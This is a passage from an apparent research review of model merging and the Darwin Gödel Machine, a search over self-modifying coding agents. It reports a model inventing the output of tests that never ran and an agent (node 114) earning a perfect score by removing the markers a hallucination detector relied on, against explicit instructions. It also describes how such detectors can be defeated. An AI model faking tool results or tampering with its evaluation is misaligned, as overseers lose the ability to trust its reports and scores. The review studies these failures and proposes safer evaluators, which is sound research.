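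Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, merged models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give bad medical or risky financial advice. Such training can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Merging a medical model with a financial one preserved 83 to 96% of the broad misalignment expected from the parent models. Merging a misaligned model in equal parts with a harmless model preserved only about 1%.

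The narrow behaviour faded more slowly than the broad misalignment. In one medical model, when a harmless partner made up 40% of the mix, 37% of the bad medical advice remained, compared with 10% of the broad misalignment. A merged model could pass a general safety check and still give dangerous answers in one field. These experiments merged only adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a frozen model. They also fixed the proportions in advance, so they show that a merged model can inherit these behaviours, but they don't test the effect of selection.

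Merging can also weaken safe behaviour. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that merging instruction-tuned models back towards their base lowered their safety scores on ToxiGen, a test for toxic text, but barely changed their scores on a test of hazardous knowledge. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes merged models that nominally refused a harmful request but then spent much of the answer explaining what people typically do in such cases. By contrast, *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) reports that averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning recovers some of the safety lost in fine-tuning and improves performance on the new task.

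## The Darwin Gödel Machine and its archive of self-modifying agents

The candidates in the Darwin Gödel Machine are coding agents that produce their own successors, unlike the candidates in FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and model merging. Zhang and colleagues took the archive from evolutionary search and the idea of a self-rewriting program from the Gödel machine, a theoretical design more than twenty years old.

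### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that decides whether to rewrite. It starts with two components. An ordinary problem solver earns rewards by acting on the outside world, while a proof searcher works through possible rewrites and possible proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite only after finding a proof that doing so immediately leads to higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Utility is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

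*u* = E[*r*(*t*) + *r*(*t* + 1) + … + *r*(*T*)],

where *r*(*t*) is the reward at the current time step, *T* is the last time step, and E stands for the expected value.

The proof must show that rewriting the code now is better than continuing to search, because the machine may find a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber concludes that the machine cannot get stuck at a local optimum, since it never accepts a change merely for being better than the present code.

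Such proofs need axioms that describe the hardware, the starting code and the environment. Kurt Gödel proved that in any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, some true statements cannot be proved. Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must therefore ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. A real machine would also miss any improvement whose proof took too long to find.

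Requiring a proof that each self-modification is beneficial would rule out almost every useful change to coding agents built on language models. Zhang and colleagues take the example of giving an agent a tool for running tests. The tool's effect depends on the model's training and on the task, and a tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another, so nobody can derive the outcome from axioms.

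The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead of requiring proof that they help. An agent modifies its own code, the new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and its score is the evidence for or against the change. Without proof, the search has no guarantee against local optima. The archive partly makes up for this, because the search can return to an older agent when the best one stops improving.

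### Forerunners

Language models wrote and improved scaffolds in several earlier systems. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that asks a language model for better versions of a solution and keeps the best one, then ran the program on its own code. Over the first few rounds, the program got better at a test problem with GPT-4 but worse with GPT-3.5. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), a fixed agent designs other agents. Gödel Agent combines both roles in one system that solves tasks and rewrites itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) introduced SICA a month before the Darwin Gödel Machine appeared. SICA edits its own codebase and improved from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified.

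Zelikman and colleagues did not consider STOP to be full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stayed the same. The same qualification applies to the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose models are frozen.

SICA's developers had trouble getting their agent to propose ideas that were both new and feasible, and warned that poor early ideas could affect the rest of a run. Zhang and colleagues describe SICA as hill-climbing and present their archive as the main difference.

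### One iteration

The search starts with one agent that Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept simple. Its editing tool can display or overwrite a whole file but cannot edit individual lines.

The Darwin Gödel Machine was tested on two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each based on a real issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the issue, and hidden tests check whether its changes fixed the problem. Polyglot tasks usually require the agent to write a single file from scratch in one of several programming languages.

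On SWE-bench, one iteration goes as follows:

1. The selection rule draws a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, receives the parent's code and the record of a task that it failed. The record includes the log of the attempt, the parent's proposed fix, the benchmark's private tests and their results. From this, o1 chooses one general improvement to the agent and writes it up in the form of a GitHub issue.
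3. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, treats that issue as a programming task and edits a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, which check that it still works as a coding agent.
5. A working child attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two agents in the archive, it attempts another 140, for a total of 200.
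6. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

In their overview of the method, Zhang and colleagues describe the parent analysing its own logs and proposing the new feature. In their experiments, however, o1 did both, because they found it reasoned better than the other models available. A parent's scaffold can therefore affect how well the parent carries out a change, but o1 proposes which change to attempt.

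The agents cannot alter model weights, the archive, or the rule that selects parents, so an agent cannot raise its chance of being selected by rewriting that rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that archive management and parent selection are ordinary code, which a coding agent could in principle edit. They kept this code fixed because their computing budget was limited and evolving the search process as well might take exponentially more compute. All the agents ran in sandboxes with strict time limits.

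### How the archive chooses a parent

Each archived agent has a weight that depends on its benchmark score *a*, written as a fraction, and on *n*, the number of its children that can edit code:

weight = [1 / (1 + exp(−10(*a* − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + *n*)].

The first factor rises with the score and equals one half when the agent solves half its tasks. The second factor shrinks as the agent has more working children. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights, and agents with a perfect score are ineligible.

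Suppose the archive holds three agents:

| Agent | Score *a* | Working children *n* | First factor | Second factor | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0 | 0.047 | 1 | 0.047 | 0.11 |
| Q | 0.5 | 4 | 0.500 | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.24 |
| R | 0.4 | 0 | 0.269 | 1 | 0.269 | 0.65 |

Q has the best score, but R is more than twice as likely to become the next parent. Before Q had any children, its weight was 0.5 and it would have been the most likely choice, with a probability of 0.61. A single working child cuts that weight to 0.25, which is enough to put R slightly ahead. P is still chosen in about one draw in nine despite its poor score.

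In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a successful agent loses its selection advantage as it produces more offspring. FunSearch's rule doesn't account for how often a program has already been a parent, so a group of high-scoring programs can keep supplying parents until the temperature or the islands change.

The count includes only working children, so an agent whose edits always break the child keeps its full weight, and the search may keep spending money on it. The second factor also doesn't depend on how well the children score, so it is the same for an agent with two excellent children as for one with two mediocre ones.

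### What the agents changed

Six edits separate the first agent from the best one in the SWE-bench run:

1. If a fix is empty or changes only test files, the agent rejects it and tries again, up to three times.
2. The editing tool can display a chosen range of lines.
3. The tool can replace one exact piece of text, where before it had to overwrite the whole file.
4. When a conversation becomes too long for the model, the agent summarises the older part and continues.
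5. The agent produces up to three solutions to each task, runs the project's existing tests on them, and has a model help choose the best.
6. Later attempts include the earlier solutions and their test results, and the model chooses only when several solutions tie for the best score.

These are sensible changes that a human engineer might also have made. The third was especially productive, and many later agents in the archive descend from the one that introduced it. Other agents tried the same kind of finer editing with different code and got very different results. An archive lets the search try several versions of an idea before settling on one.

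The lineage is about as short as those that Pelleriti and colleagues found in program search, even though the search produced 80 agents. It includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, at iterations 4 and 56. Zhang and colleagues cite these dips as evidence for keeping weaker agents as stepping stones. This interpretation is plausible, but the model's answers vary between runs, which can shift a score on 60 tasks by several percentage points, so either agent may have been just as good as its parent.

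The fifth and sixth edits can also increase the computation each task takes, since the agent may now attempt it three times. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the better agents cost more to run than the original, though some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. They don't report how the original agent would have done with the same budget per task.

### Results on the two benchmarks

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0% for the first agent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Most of the money went on model calls, and a single agent's attempt at 60 tasks cost about $350.

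On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a set of 50 tasks, which were attempted with the cheaper model o3-mini. Zhang and colleagues then tested the first and best agents on the full benchmark. The first agent scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%, so part of the best agent's score on the 50 tasks was probably luck, as with the mathematics scaffolds that Gideoni and colleagues retested. The improvement on the full benchmark is still large, and it is the better figure to quote.

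Zhang and colleagues also compared their agents with human-designed scaffolds. OpenHands, then the best open-source system whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same Claude model. Two weeks of search had produced an agent about as good as OpenHands from a much worse starting point. On Polyglot, the evolved agent clearly beat Aider, a popular coding agent whose developers had been testing it on that benchmark. The comparison counted only first attempts, whereas the public Polyglot ranking allows a second attempt after the agent has seen the test results.

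### What happens without the archive or self-modification

Zhang and colleagues tested the main parts of the system by running three altered versions. In one, the first agent made every edit, so later agents never worked on their own code. Another had no archive and always modified the latest working agent. A third, greedy version always chose the highest-scoring agent as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, 50 tasks (%) |
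|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Greedy parent selection | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Fixed modifier | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The full system did best on both benchmarks. Without an archive, the search barely improved on SWE-bench and ended where it began on Polyglot. But that version is a weak baseline, because it has to build on its latest agent even when the last edit made the agent worse, whereas ordinary hill-climbing would reject such an edit.

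The greedy version is a fairer test of whether weaker agents are worth keeping as parents. It trailed the full system by 10.3 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot. (A score of 39.7% does not correspond to a whole number of tasks out of either 60 or 200, so some tasks probably dropped out of the count.)

With the fixed modifier, the search still achieved well over half of the full system's gain on each benchmark, but it produced fewer usable agents. On SWE-bench, 26 of its 80 agents (32.5%) could edit code, compared with 41 of 80 (51.3%) in the full system.

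Each SWE-bench run without self-modification or without an archive cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. Zhang and colleagues argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stagnates. The scores of the version without self-modification did level off early, but a second $10,000 run would have tested their argument directly.

The small number of repeats is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the 38.0% in the table was probably not a lucky run. They report no repeats of the altered versions and none of the full system on SWE-bench. On the 50 Polyglot tasks, the full system solved 19, the greedy version 15, and the fixed-modifier version 14. These differences are in the expected direction, but with only one run of each altered version,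 it is impossible to tell how much of them a second run would reproduce. The SWE-bench differences are larger but come from even fewer runs.

### Whether the improvements transfer

A scaffold might improve its score by adapting to one model or one benchmark. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by changing the model or the benchmark after the search had finished:

| Where the agent evolved | Where they tested it | First agent (%) | Evolved agent (%) |
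|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well to another benchmark and to a newer model. It did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved there, although SWE-bench contains only Python tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower than its predecessor with the original scaffold's crude tools, but solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks with the evolved scaffold.

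The Polyglot agent transferred much less, gaining only about one point over the first agent with either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but of the two benchmarks, only SWE-bench supports this. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the original scaffold also scored higher than o3-mini with the evolved one, so changing the model raised the score more than the search did.

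They also tested transfer between programming languages by running a search that used only Polyglot's Python tasks. On the other languages, the resulting agent did somewhat worse than one that had evolved on all the languages, but far better than the first agent. The improvements from the Polyglot search therefore seem to have carried over between languages but to have helped mainly o3-mini.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that solves more coding tasks will also be better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. In the Polyglot run, however, o3-mini attempted the benchmark tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agent's code. The evolved scaffold more than doubled o3-mini's score on the full benchmark but raised Claude's by only 1.3 points. If Polyglot scores reflect programming ability, the agents making those edits had barely improved at programming. They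 may still have improved at editing a larger codebase, which Polyglot does not measure well.

Sakana AI's announcement, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents the link between coding and self-improvement as a finding. The research paper is more careful and calls it a key assumption. Zelikman and colleagues had already noted in their work on STOP that a program better at improving other code is not necessarily better at improving itself.

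### The choice of tasks and the private tests

The SWE-bench score comes from a narrow selection of tasks. According to the lists in the paper's appendix, the first 10 are all from Django, a framework for building websites. The next 50 are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, which generates documentation. Of the last 140, 118 are from Django and 22 are from Astropy, an astronomy library. Django therefore accounts for 153 of the 200 tasks, and nine of the benchmark's 12 projects are not represented.

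This does not make the tasks easier, since OpenHands scored 53.0% on the full benchmark and 51.0% on these 200. But a scaffold could adapt to the way Django organises its code and tests, and a score that comes mostly from Django would not reveal it. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) follows Zhang and colleagues in using the same 50 Django and Sphinx tasks, which makes its results easier to compare with theirs but no more representative.

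The final SWE-bench score of 50.0% comes from the same tasks that guided selection. Strong agents had to attempt 140 new tasks, which reduces the effect of luck, but the system then used those results to rank them. Zhang and colleagues did not test the winner on the 300 tasks it had never attempted. The 50.0% is probably somewhat too high, given that scores fell when they moved to the full Polyglot benchmark.

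Answers to particular tasks could also, in principle, have leaked into the scaffold through o1, which saw the private tests for each failed task and wrote the issue given to the parent agent. The instructions to o1 called for general improvements and ruled out anything specific to one project. Zhang and colleagues also read the logs and edits and found no hard-coded solutions, though in a separate experiment on faked tool use they caught an agent gaming its evaluator.

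The six edits in the winning lineage are all general changes to the way the agent views files, edits text or chooses among solutions, and none contains an answer to a Django problem. The gains on Polyglot are further evidence that the improvements are general, since o1 had not seen Polyglot's tests during the SWE-bench run. The private tests may still have helped o1 choose which general improvements to try first, so the run does not show how well the method works without access to them.

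### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers stop using SWE-bench Verified to measure progress at the frontier, citing faulty tests and contamination (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

To look for faulty tests, OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

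- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of one particular solution. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, although the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix with a differently named function fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

The percentage applies to difficult tasks, which are more likely to have bad tests. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, not counting any flawed tasks among those OpenAI did not review. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, having previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%.

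Contamination means that a model saw the tasks or their solutions during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only the identifier of one Django task, Gemini returned details of the description and the corrected code word for word.

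Four of the 200 tasks that Zhang and colleagues used are among those OpenAI uses to illustrate contamination. OpenAI tested newer models than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its results do not establish that the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents were recalling solutions. But the tasks come from public code that many developers use for training, so contamination was a risk from the start.

Both flaws cast more doubt on the final score than on the improvement. The first and last agents used the same model weights, so any solution the model remembered was available to both, and a test that rejects correct fixes would count against both. Some bias could remain, because an agent that makes three attempts has more chances to recall a fix than an agent that makes one. But contamination seems unlikely to account for most of a 30-point gain, and it cannot explain why the third edit was so much more useful than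 other attempts to improve the same tool.

### How far newer models have moved on

A score of 50% on SWE-bench Verified was close to the best open-source result in April 2025, although some closed systems already scored higher. By February 2026, the best result was 80.9%, according to OpenAI.

Other agents have also passed it. Zhou and colleagues list Live-SWE-agent, which creates tools while it works on a task, at 75.4% on the full benchmark. MemCoder, which draws on a project's history of past changes, reached 77.8%. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later result of 78.3% on the 60-task subset with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 93.3% on Polyglot with the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's highest score on the full Polyglot benchmark was 36.8%, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

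Scores have also risen quickly on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended as a replacement. In a later audit of the benchmark, OpenAI noted that frontier models had gone from 23.3% to 80.3% on its public tasks in eight months.

Better models can also reduce the need for an elaborate scaffold. Epoch AI's standard test now uses a simple loop with a shell and two editing tools, not much more than the first Darwin Gödel Machine agent had. Zhang and colleagues concede that newer models may need less help on current coding benchmarks, but they expect external memory, parallel attempts and separate checking to remain useful on harder tasks, because a model cannot do all of this internally.

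The size of the gain may depend heavily on the starting point. Live-SWE-agent began at 70.6%, 20 points above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score, and gained 4.8 points from the tools it made. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with an editing tool that could only overwrite whole files, which left far more for a better scaffold to fix.

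## Faked test logs and removed markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

Sakana AI describes two incidents from the Darwin Gödel Machine research in one passage of its announcement, which makes them easy to confuse. In the first, a language model wrote out the results of tests that had never run. The researchers then set up a separate search to fix this fault, and in that search an agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that would have revealed the faked results. The two incidents probably have different causes, and only the removal of the markers clearly counts as reward hacking.

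### The tests that never ran

When a coding agent tests its work, the model writes a request in a fixed format, and the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. But the model can also write ordinary text that looks like a request followed by its output, in which case the scaffold runs nothing.

Zhang and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the model behind their SWE-bench agents, tended to fake test logs when its context was very long and included all its earlier tool calls and their outputs. In one example from a Django task, Claude said it would run the tests for the code that opens a PostgreSQL command line. It wrote out the command, then invented output in which six tests passed in 0.001 seconds. It then explained what each test had verified and said the tests ran so quickly because they only imitate the database program.

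The invented passage has labels for the tool's name, its input, its result and the model's response to that result. The logging code that Zhang and colleagues published from their later experiment has markers for the same four. Claude seems to have continued the pattern of the transcript it was given, writing the scaffold's part as well as its own.

The invented output then stayed in the conversation. According to Sakana AI, the agent later treated its code changes as having passed all the unit tests.

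### Hallucination or reward hacking

In their paper, Zhang and colleagues call the faked log a hallucination by the model and use "objective hacking", their term for reward hacking, only for the removed markers. Sakana AI's announcement instead gives the faked log as an example of the system having "hacked its reward function".

The paper's description is better, because reward hacking requires a high score and the faked log could not have produced one directly. SWE-bench's hidden tests determine the score, and what the agent wrote about its own testing doesn't affect their results. If anything, a faked log should lower the score, because an agent that treats its code as tested may stop before it finds the mistakes.

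Sakana AI also writes that the model "seems to know it should run the unit tests". That is probably right, since its instructions covered how to run them. But a model can write test output because it normally comes next in a transcript, without representing that the tests never ran.

Calling the fault a hallucination places it among known faults of language models but does not explain it. *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment* describes two common kinds of tool hallucination, in which a model picks an unsuitable tool or misuses a suitable one. Its proposed remedy gives the model more options, such as delaying the tool call or asking for clarification. Inventing a tool's output is a different and arguably worse fault, because a misused tool at least returns a real result or error message.

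### The search for a cure

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine for 150 iterations, scoring agents on hallucination instead of coding ability. They tested each agent on only three SWE-bench tasks because they thought an agent that faked tool calls on one task would probably do so on others. They kept the other settings from the main runs, so o1 presumably still proposed each improvement for the parent agent to carry out.

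Whenever a tool actually runs, the scaffold adds special markers to the record. These markers appear in Claude's context, so Claude tends to copy them into its own text when it fakes a tool call. The detector searches Claude's text for these markers, which should never appear there.

| Situation | Markers in the scaffold's record | Markers in Claude's own text | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|---|
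| Claude makes only real tool calls | Yes | No | No hallucination |
| Claude fakes a call and copies the markers | Yes | Yes | Hallucination |
| The scaffold no longer writes markers, and Claude fakes a call | No | No | No hallucination |

The detector can therefore report no faked calls either because Claude has stopped faking them or because Claude has no markers to copy. The detector would also miss a faked call that left the markers out.

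On each task, an agent earned up to one point for having no detected hallucinations. If it had none, it could earn up to one more for using a tool in every call to Claude. The final score, out of 2, was the average over the three tasks. The second point makes it harder to score well by hiding hallucinations, because an agent that fakes a tool call has not used a tool. But it also penalises replies that didn't need a tool.

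Zhang and colleagues hid the detection functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that objective hacking was more frequent when the functions were visible, but give no counts. The agents could still see the code that wrote the markers, because it was part of their scaffold, and were told not to change the markers.

### What node 96 and node 114 did

In the family tree of agents, node 96 had the second-highest score, 1.67, and Zhang and colleagues found no objective hacking in it. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool use so that the agent could recognise a faked call. Later edits included various attempted remedies, such as deleting a faked call from the output when the agent's records indicated that no tool had run.

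If each point is all or nothing, an average of 1.67 over three tasks must come from two tasks with 2 points and one with 1. Node 96 would then have had no detected hallucination on any task, and would have lost one point because one of Claude's replies used no tool. Deleting faked calls could produce this result, because the detector would find nothing even though the tool hadn't run.

Such a filter only partly fixes the problem, since Claude still invents output and the agent then discards it. The filter also removes the text that the detector searches, which makes it closer to hacking than the contrast with node 114 suggests. The difference is that removing the false test results from the conversation also prevents the agent from relying on them later.

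Node 114, which scored 2.0, changed how the scaffold records tool use. The parent's code stored a tool's name, input and result as three entries, each with its own marker. The new code stored them in one entry, with plain field names instead of markers, and made the same kind of change to the model's response. A comment in the new code reads "Use structured format instead of text markers".

The change disabled the detector, even though the new record contains the same information as the old one. In another project, a reviewer might well have approved it as a tidier format. Zhang and colleagues report that node 114 had not solved the underlying problem, but they don't describe how they checked this or explain how the agent also earned the point for using tools in every call.

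This edit is tampering as well as reward hacking, because it changed code that records results and made the score misleading. It left the detector unchanged. The agent could not reach the code that computed the score, but that code's input came from the agent's own scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues say that node 114 reached its score quickly, meaning after only two modifications in its lineage. If they numbered the agents in order of creation, the search had already produced more than a hundred others by then. The archive had kept an agent only one edit away from the start, and the search went back to it. Earlier sections described returning to earlier agents as a way to recover useful stepping stones, and it works just as well for finding shortcuts. Two modifications also leave little room for selection to have gradually made node 114's ancestors better at evading the detector.

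### Whether node 114 could have had offspring

In the main runs, an agent is eligible to be a parent only if its score is below 1, which is a perfect score there. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how they fitted this rule to a score that runs from 0 to 2, and the answer determines whether node 114 could pass on its edit:

- If they used the rule unchanged, it excluded every agent with a score of 1 or more, including both node 96 and node 114. The search could then never have built on its best agents, so this seems unlikely to be what they intended.
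- If they halved the scores first, node 96 had about 0.83 and stayed eligible, while node 114 had exactly 1 and did not.
- If they dropped the exclusion, or raised the limit above 2, node 114 was eligible and its score gave it almost the greatest possible weight.

The paper's text mentions no descendants of node 114. Any descendants might appear in the paper's family tree or in the models' output logs from all its experiments, which Zhang and colleagues link to in the guide to their released code. The guide lists a single entry point for running the search and no separate script for the hallucination experiment.

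Whether the rule excluded node 114 matters because its offspring would have inherited the scaffold without markers. Unless an offspring restored the markers, the detector would have found no hallucination in it, even if it faked tool calls. With about 36 iterations left, selection could have filled part of the archive with agents whose scores no longer measured hallucination. If the rule did exclude node 114, the false score affected only the choice of the best agent.

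Excluding perfect scorers presumably avoids spending effort on agents that have no measurable room to improve. As a side effect, it ends the lineage of any agent that hacks its way to a perfect score, but it doesn't stop a hack that falls just short. On the halved scale, an agent that scored 1.9 out of 2 would have been eligible, with nearly the maximum weight.

### Three explanations

Each incident has three possible explanations. The frozen model may already have tended to behave that way, regardless of what the search was selecting for. It may have been trying to get a higher score. Or it may have made an edit for some other reason, and the edit happened to raise the score. These explanations can overlap, since a model's existing habits produce the edits that raise its score.

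An existing tendency in Claude is by far the best explanation for the faked log. Zhang and colleagues link the fault to very long contexts, not to any particular edit to the scaffold. The invented text follows the layout of real tool records, as it would if Claude were imitating them. The fault also did not improve the SWE-bench score, so there is little reason to think Claude was trying to raise it. Selection could have spread the fault only if some edit had both made faked calls more common and raised the coding score, and Zhang and colleagues report no such edit.

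The scaffold still affects how often faked calls occur, because it controls how much of the earlier record stays in the context. An edit like the one that made the winning SWE-bench agent summarise long conversations could reduce faked calls even though nobody selected for that.

(This explanation moves the question back a step. Claude's training may have rewarded convincing reports of success, in which case the tendency could itself be a product of reward hacking during training. The Darwin Gödel Machine's logs cannot settle that.)

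Node 114 is harder to explain. Several facts suggest that the edit was meant to raise the score. The instructions prohibited changing the markers, yet the comment in the code shows that the change was intended to replace them. Objective hacking was also more common when agents could see how the detector worked, as one would expect if some agents used that knowledge in their edits.

But node 114 came from a run where the detection functions were hidden, and its edit has a plausible ordinary purpose, since programmers often replace text markers with structured records. A model might also have proposed the change as a genuine fix, reasoning that Claude was copying the markers and would copy a structured record less often. An edit made for either reason would have received the same perfect score.

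The comparison between hidden and visible functions is weaker evidence than it appears. Making the functions visible may also have given the agents more code to change, and so more to break through careless edits. Without counts, the size of the difference is also unknown.

Zhang and colleagues print the edit but not the issue o1 wrote to prompt it, so it is unclear which model proposed the change of format. Claude may have followed a request from o1 for structured records at the expense of another instruction, or it may have chosen the new format itself when o1 asked only for fewer hallucinations. On the published evidence, the change is at least as likely to have been an ordinary edit that happened to raise the score as an attempt to defeat the detector.

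### Tests that could separate them

The easiest test is to read the logs for node 114, which should contain the issue that o1 wrote and whatever Claude wrote while making the edit. A remark about avoiding detection would be strong evidence that the edit was meant to raise the score. Finding no such remark would be weaker evidence that the edit had an ordinary purpose, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that influences its output.

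A replay like those that Pelleriti and colleagues ran for program search would show how typical the edit was. Researchers could give Claude the code of node 114's parent and the original issue a hundred times, then another hundred times with every mention of hallucination and scoring removed. If the markers disappeared in 30 of the first hundred edits and 28 of the second, the cause would be a general habit of rewriting logs. If the counts were 30 and 2, the mentions of hallucination and scoring would be causing the removals. Counts of 1 and 1 would suggest a rare edit that the search happened to produce and the score then rewarded.

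Finding the cause of the faked log requires a different replay, one that tests both the starting scaffold and an evolved one at several context lengths. If Claude faked calls equally often with both scaffolds at the same context length, the search would not have contributed to the faking.

Another control is a search that chooses parents at random. Agents would still make edits and receive scores, but a high score would bring no extra offspring. If edits that remove the markers appeared as often as before, selection would not be needed to produce them. If they also made up a smaller share of the archive than before, selection would be responsible for their spread. The control would probably show little about selection for node 114 alone, because its lineage was so short. It would be more useful for studying many generations.

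To better compare hidden and visible detectors, researchers could let the agent read the detection functions but not edit them. Any increase in hacking would then come from knowing how detection works, not from having more code to break. They could also add decoy markers that look like the real ones and carry the same instruction not to change them, but don't affect the score. Removing mostly real markers would suggest that the agent was aiming at the score, since careless tidying would remove both kinds equally often. The decoy test works only if the agent can tell which markers the detector uses.

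All of this would cost little compared with the original research. At the main run's rate of $350 for 60 tasks, testing 150 agents on three tasks each would cost about $2,600, plus the edits. An exact replay would also require access to the same version of Claude.

### Deception, survival and scheming

Deception here means causing a false belief in order to gain something by it. The faked log could mislead a person who read it, but it also misled the agent, which carried on as if its code had passed the tests. An agent deliberately hiding untested code would have had no reason to rely on the false result.

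Node 114's score was misleading, but there was no visible attempt to conceal the edit. It was in the archive as an ordinary code change, with a comment that correctly described what it replaced. The edit was still a failure, because it violated an explicit instruction. Models also break instructions through carelessness or because two instructions conflict, and the published material does not rule out either explanation.

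Neither incident is evidence that the agents wanted to survive. A high score could bring an agent more offspring, but nothing in the published account suggests that the agents acted for that reason. The o1 prompt that Zhang and colleagues published for the main SWE-bench run doesn't mention the archive or parent selection.

Scheming is a stronger claim still, because it means that a model pursues its own goal while hiding this from the people who oversee it. Evidence for it would have to include a goal that persists across situations and behaviour that changes depending on whether the model is being observed. Neither incident provides such evidence. The incidents do not rule out scheming, but they would look the same without it. Zhang and colleagues say that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents.

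### Why intent matters less for oversight

*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) defines tampering by comparing a system before and after an edit, regardless of the model's intent, because a false test result has the same effect on a person who relies on it whatever produced it. The paper's automated audit flagged 63.1% of the Darwin Gödel Machine iterations it examined, although that figure depends on a language model's judgement.

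The faked log shows that the records human supervisors read can be unreliable. Part of an agent's log comes from the scaffold, which runs the commands, and part comes from the model, which can write anything. If both parts look alike, a reader can't tell a real test result from a fake one. The sandbox could keep its own list of the commands that ran, stored where the agent can't write. Comparing that list with the log would have exposed the six invented tests.

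Node 114 shows why hiding the evaluator is not enough. The detector relied on markers written by code the agents could edit, and it counted missing markers as success. A safer evaluator would compare the number of markers in the scaffold's record with the sandbox's own count of tool calls. If tools had run but the record contained no markers, it would reject the result as invalid instead of awarding a perfect score.

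Schmidhuber's requirement of proof would not have closed this gap, because it protects the utility function as written, including any mistakes in it. *Goedel Machines* considers whether the machine might replace its utility function with a "bogus" one that promises large rewards, and answers that it could do so only after proving that the change is useful according to its present utility function. Node 114 left the scoring function unchanged and removed the markers instead. If the detector's score had been the machine's utility, removing the markers would have raised that utility, and a proof that it did so would have been correct.

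The researchers caught the edit by reading it. Sakana AI says the hack was easy to detect in this case and credits the archive, which keeps a traceable record of every change. It also says that agents removed the markers "in some cases", whereas the paper describes only node 114. Reading edits by hand is practical for 150 agents, particularly when a perfect score after two modifications gives researchers a reason to look closely. It would be much harder in a search with thousands of agents, or if a hack raised the score only slightly. In this run, automatically choosing the agent with the highest score would have selected node 114 over node 96.

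## Later systems that widen what selection can reach

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets agents rewrite their scaffolds but fixes the rest of the search. Four later systems each change one main part of that fixed procedure:

| Part of the search | Darwin Gödel Machine | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| How the search values a parent | By its own score, with a penalty for each working child | Huxley-Gödel Machine: by the results of the agent and all its descendants |
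| What decides which edit to make | A fixed prompt to o1 | Hyperagents: code that the agents can edit |
| What evidence guides the edit | One agent's log of one failed task | Mendel Gödel Machine: logs from two tasks or two agents |
| What scores the agents | A fixed benchmark | Red Queen Gödel Machine: evaluators that evolve as well |

None of these later systems changes the foundation model's weights. They differ in how much an agent's own behaviour can affect how many successors its lineage gets.

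### Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging an agent by its descendants

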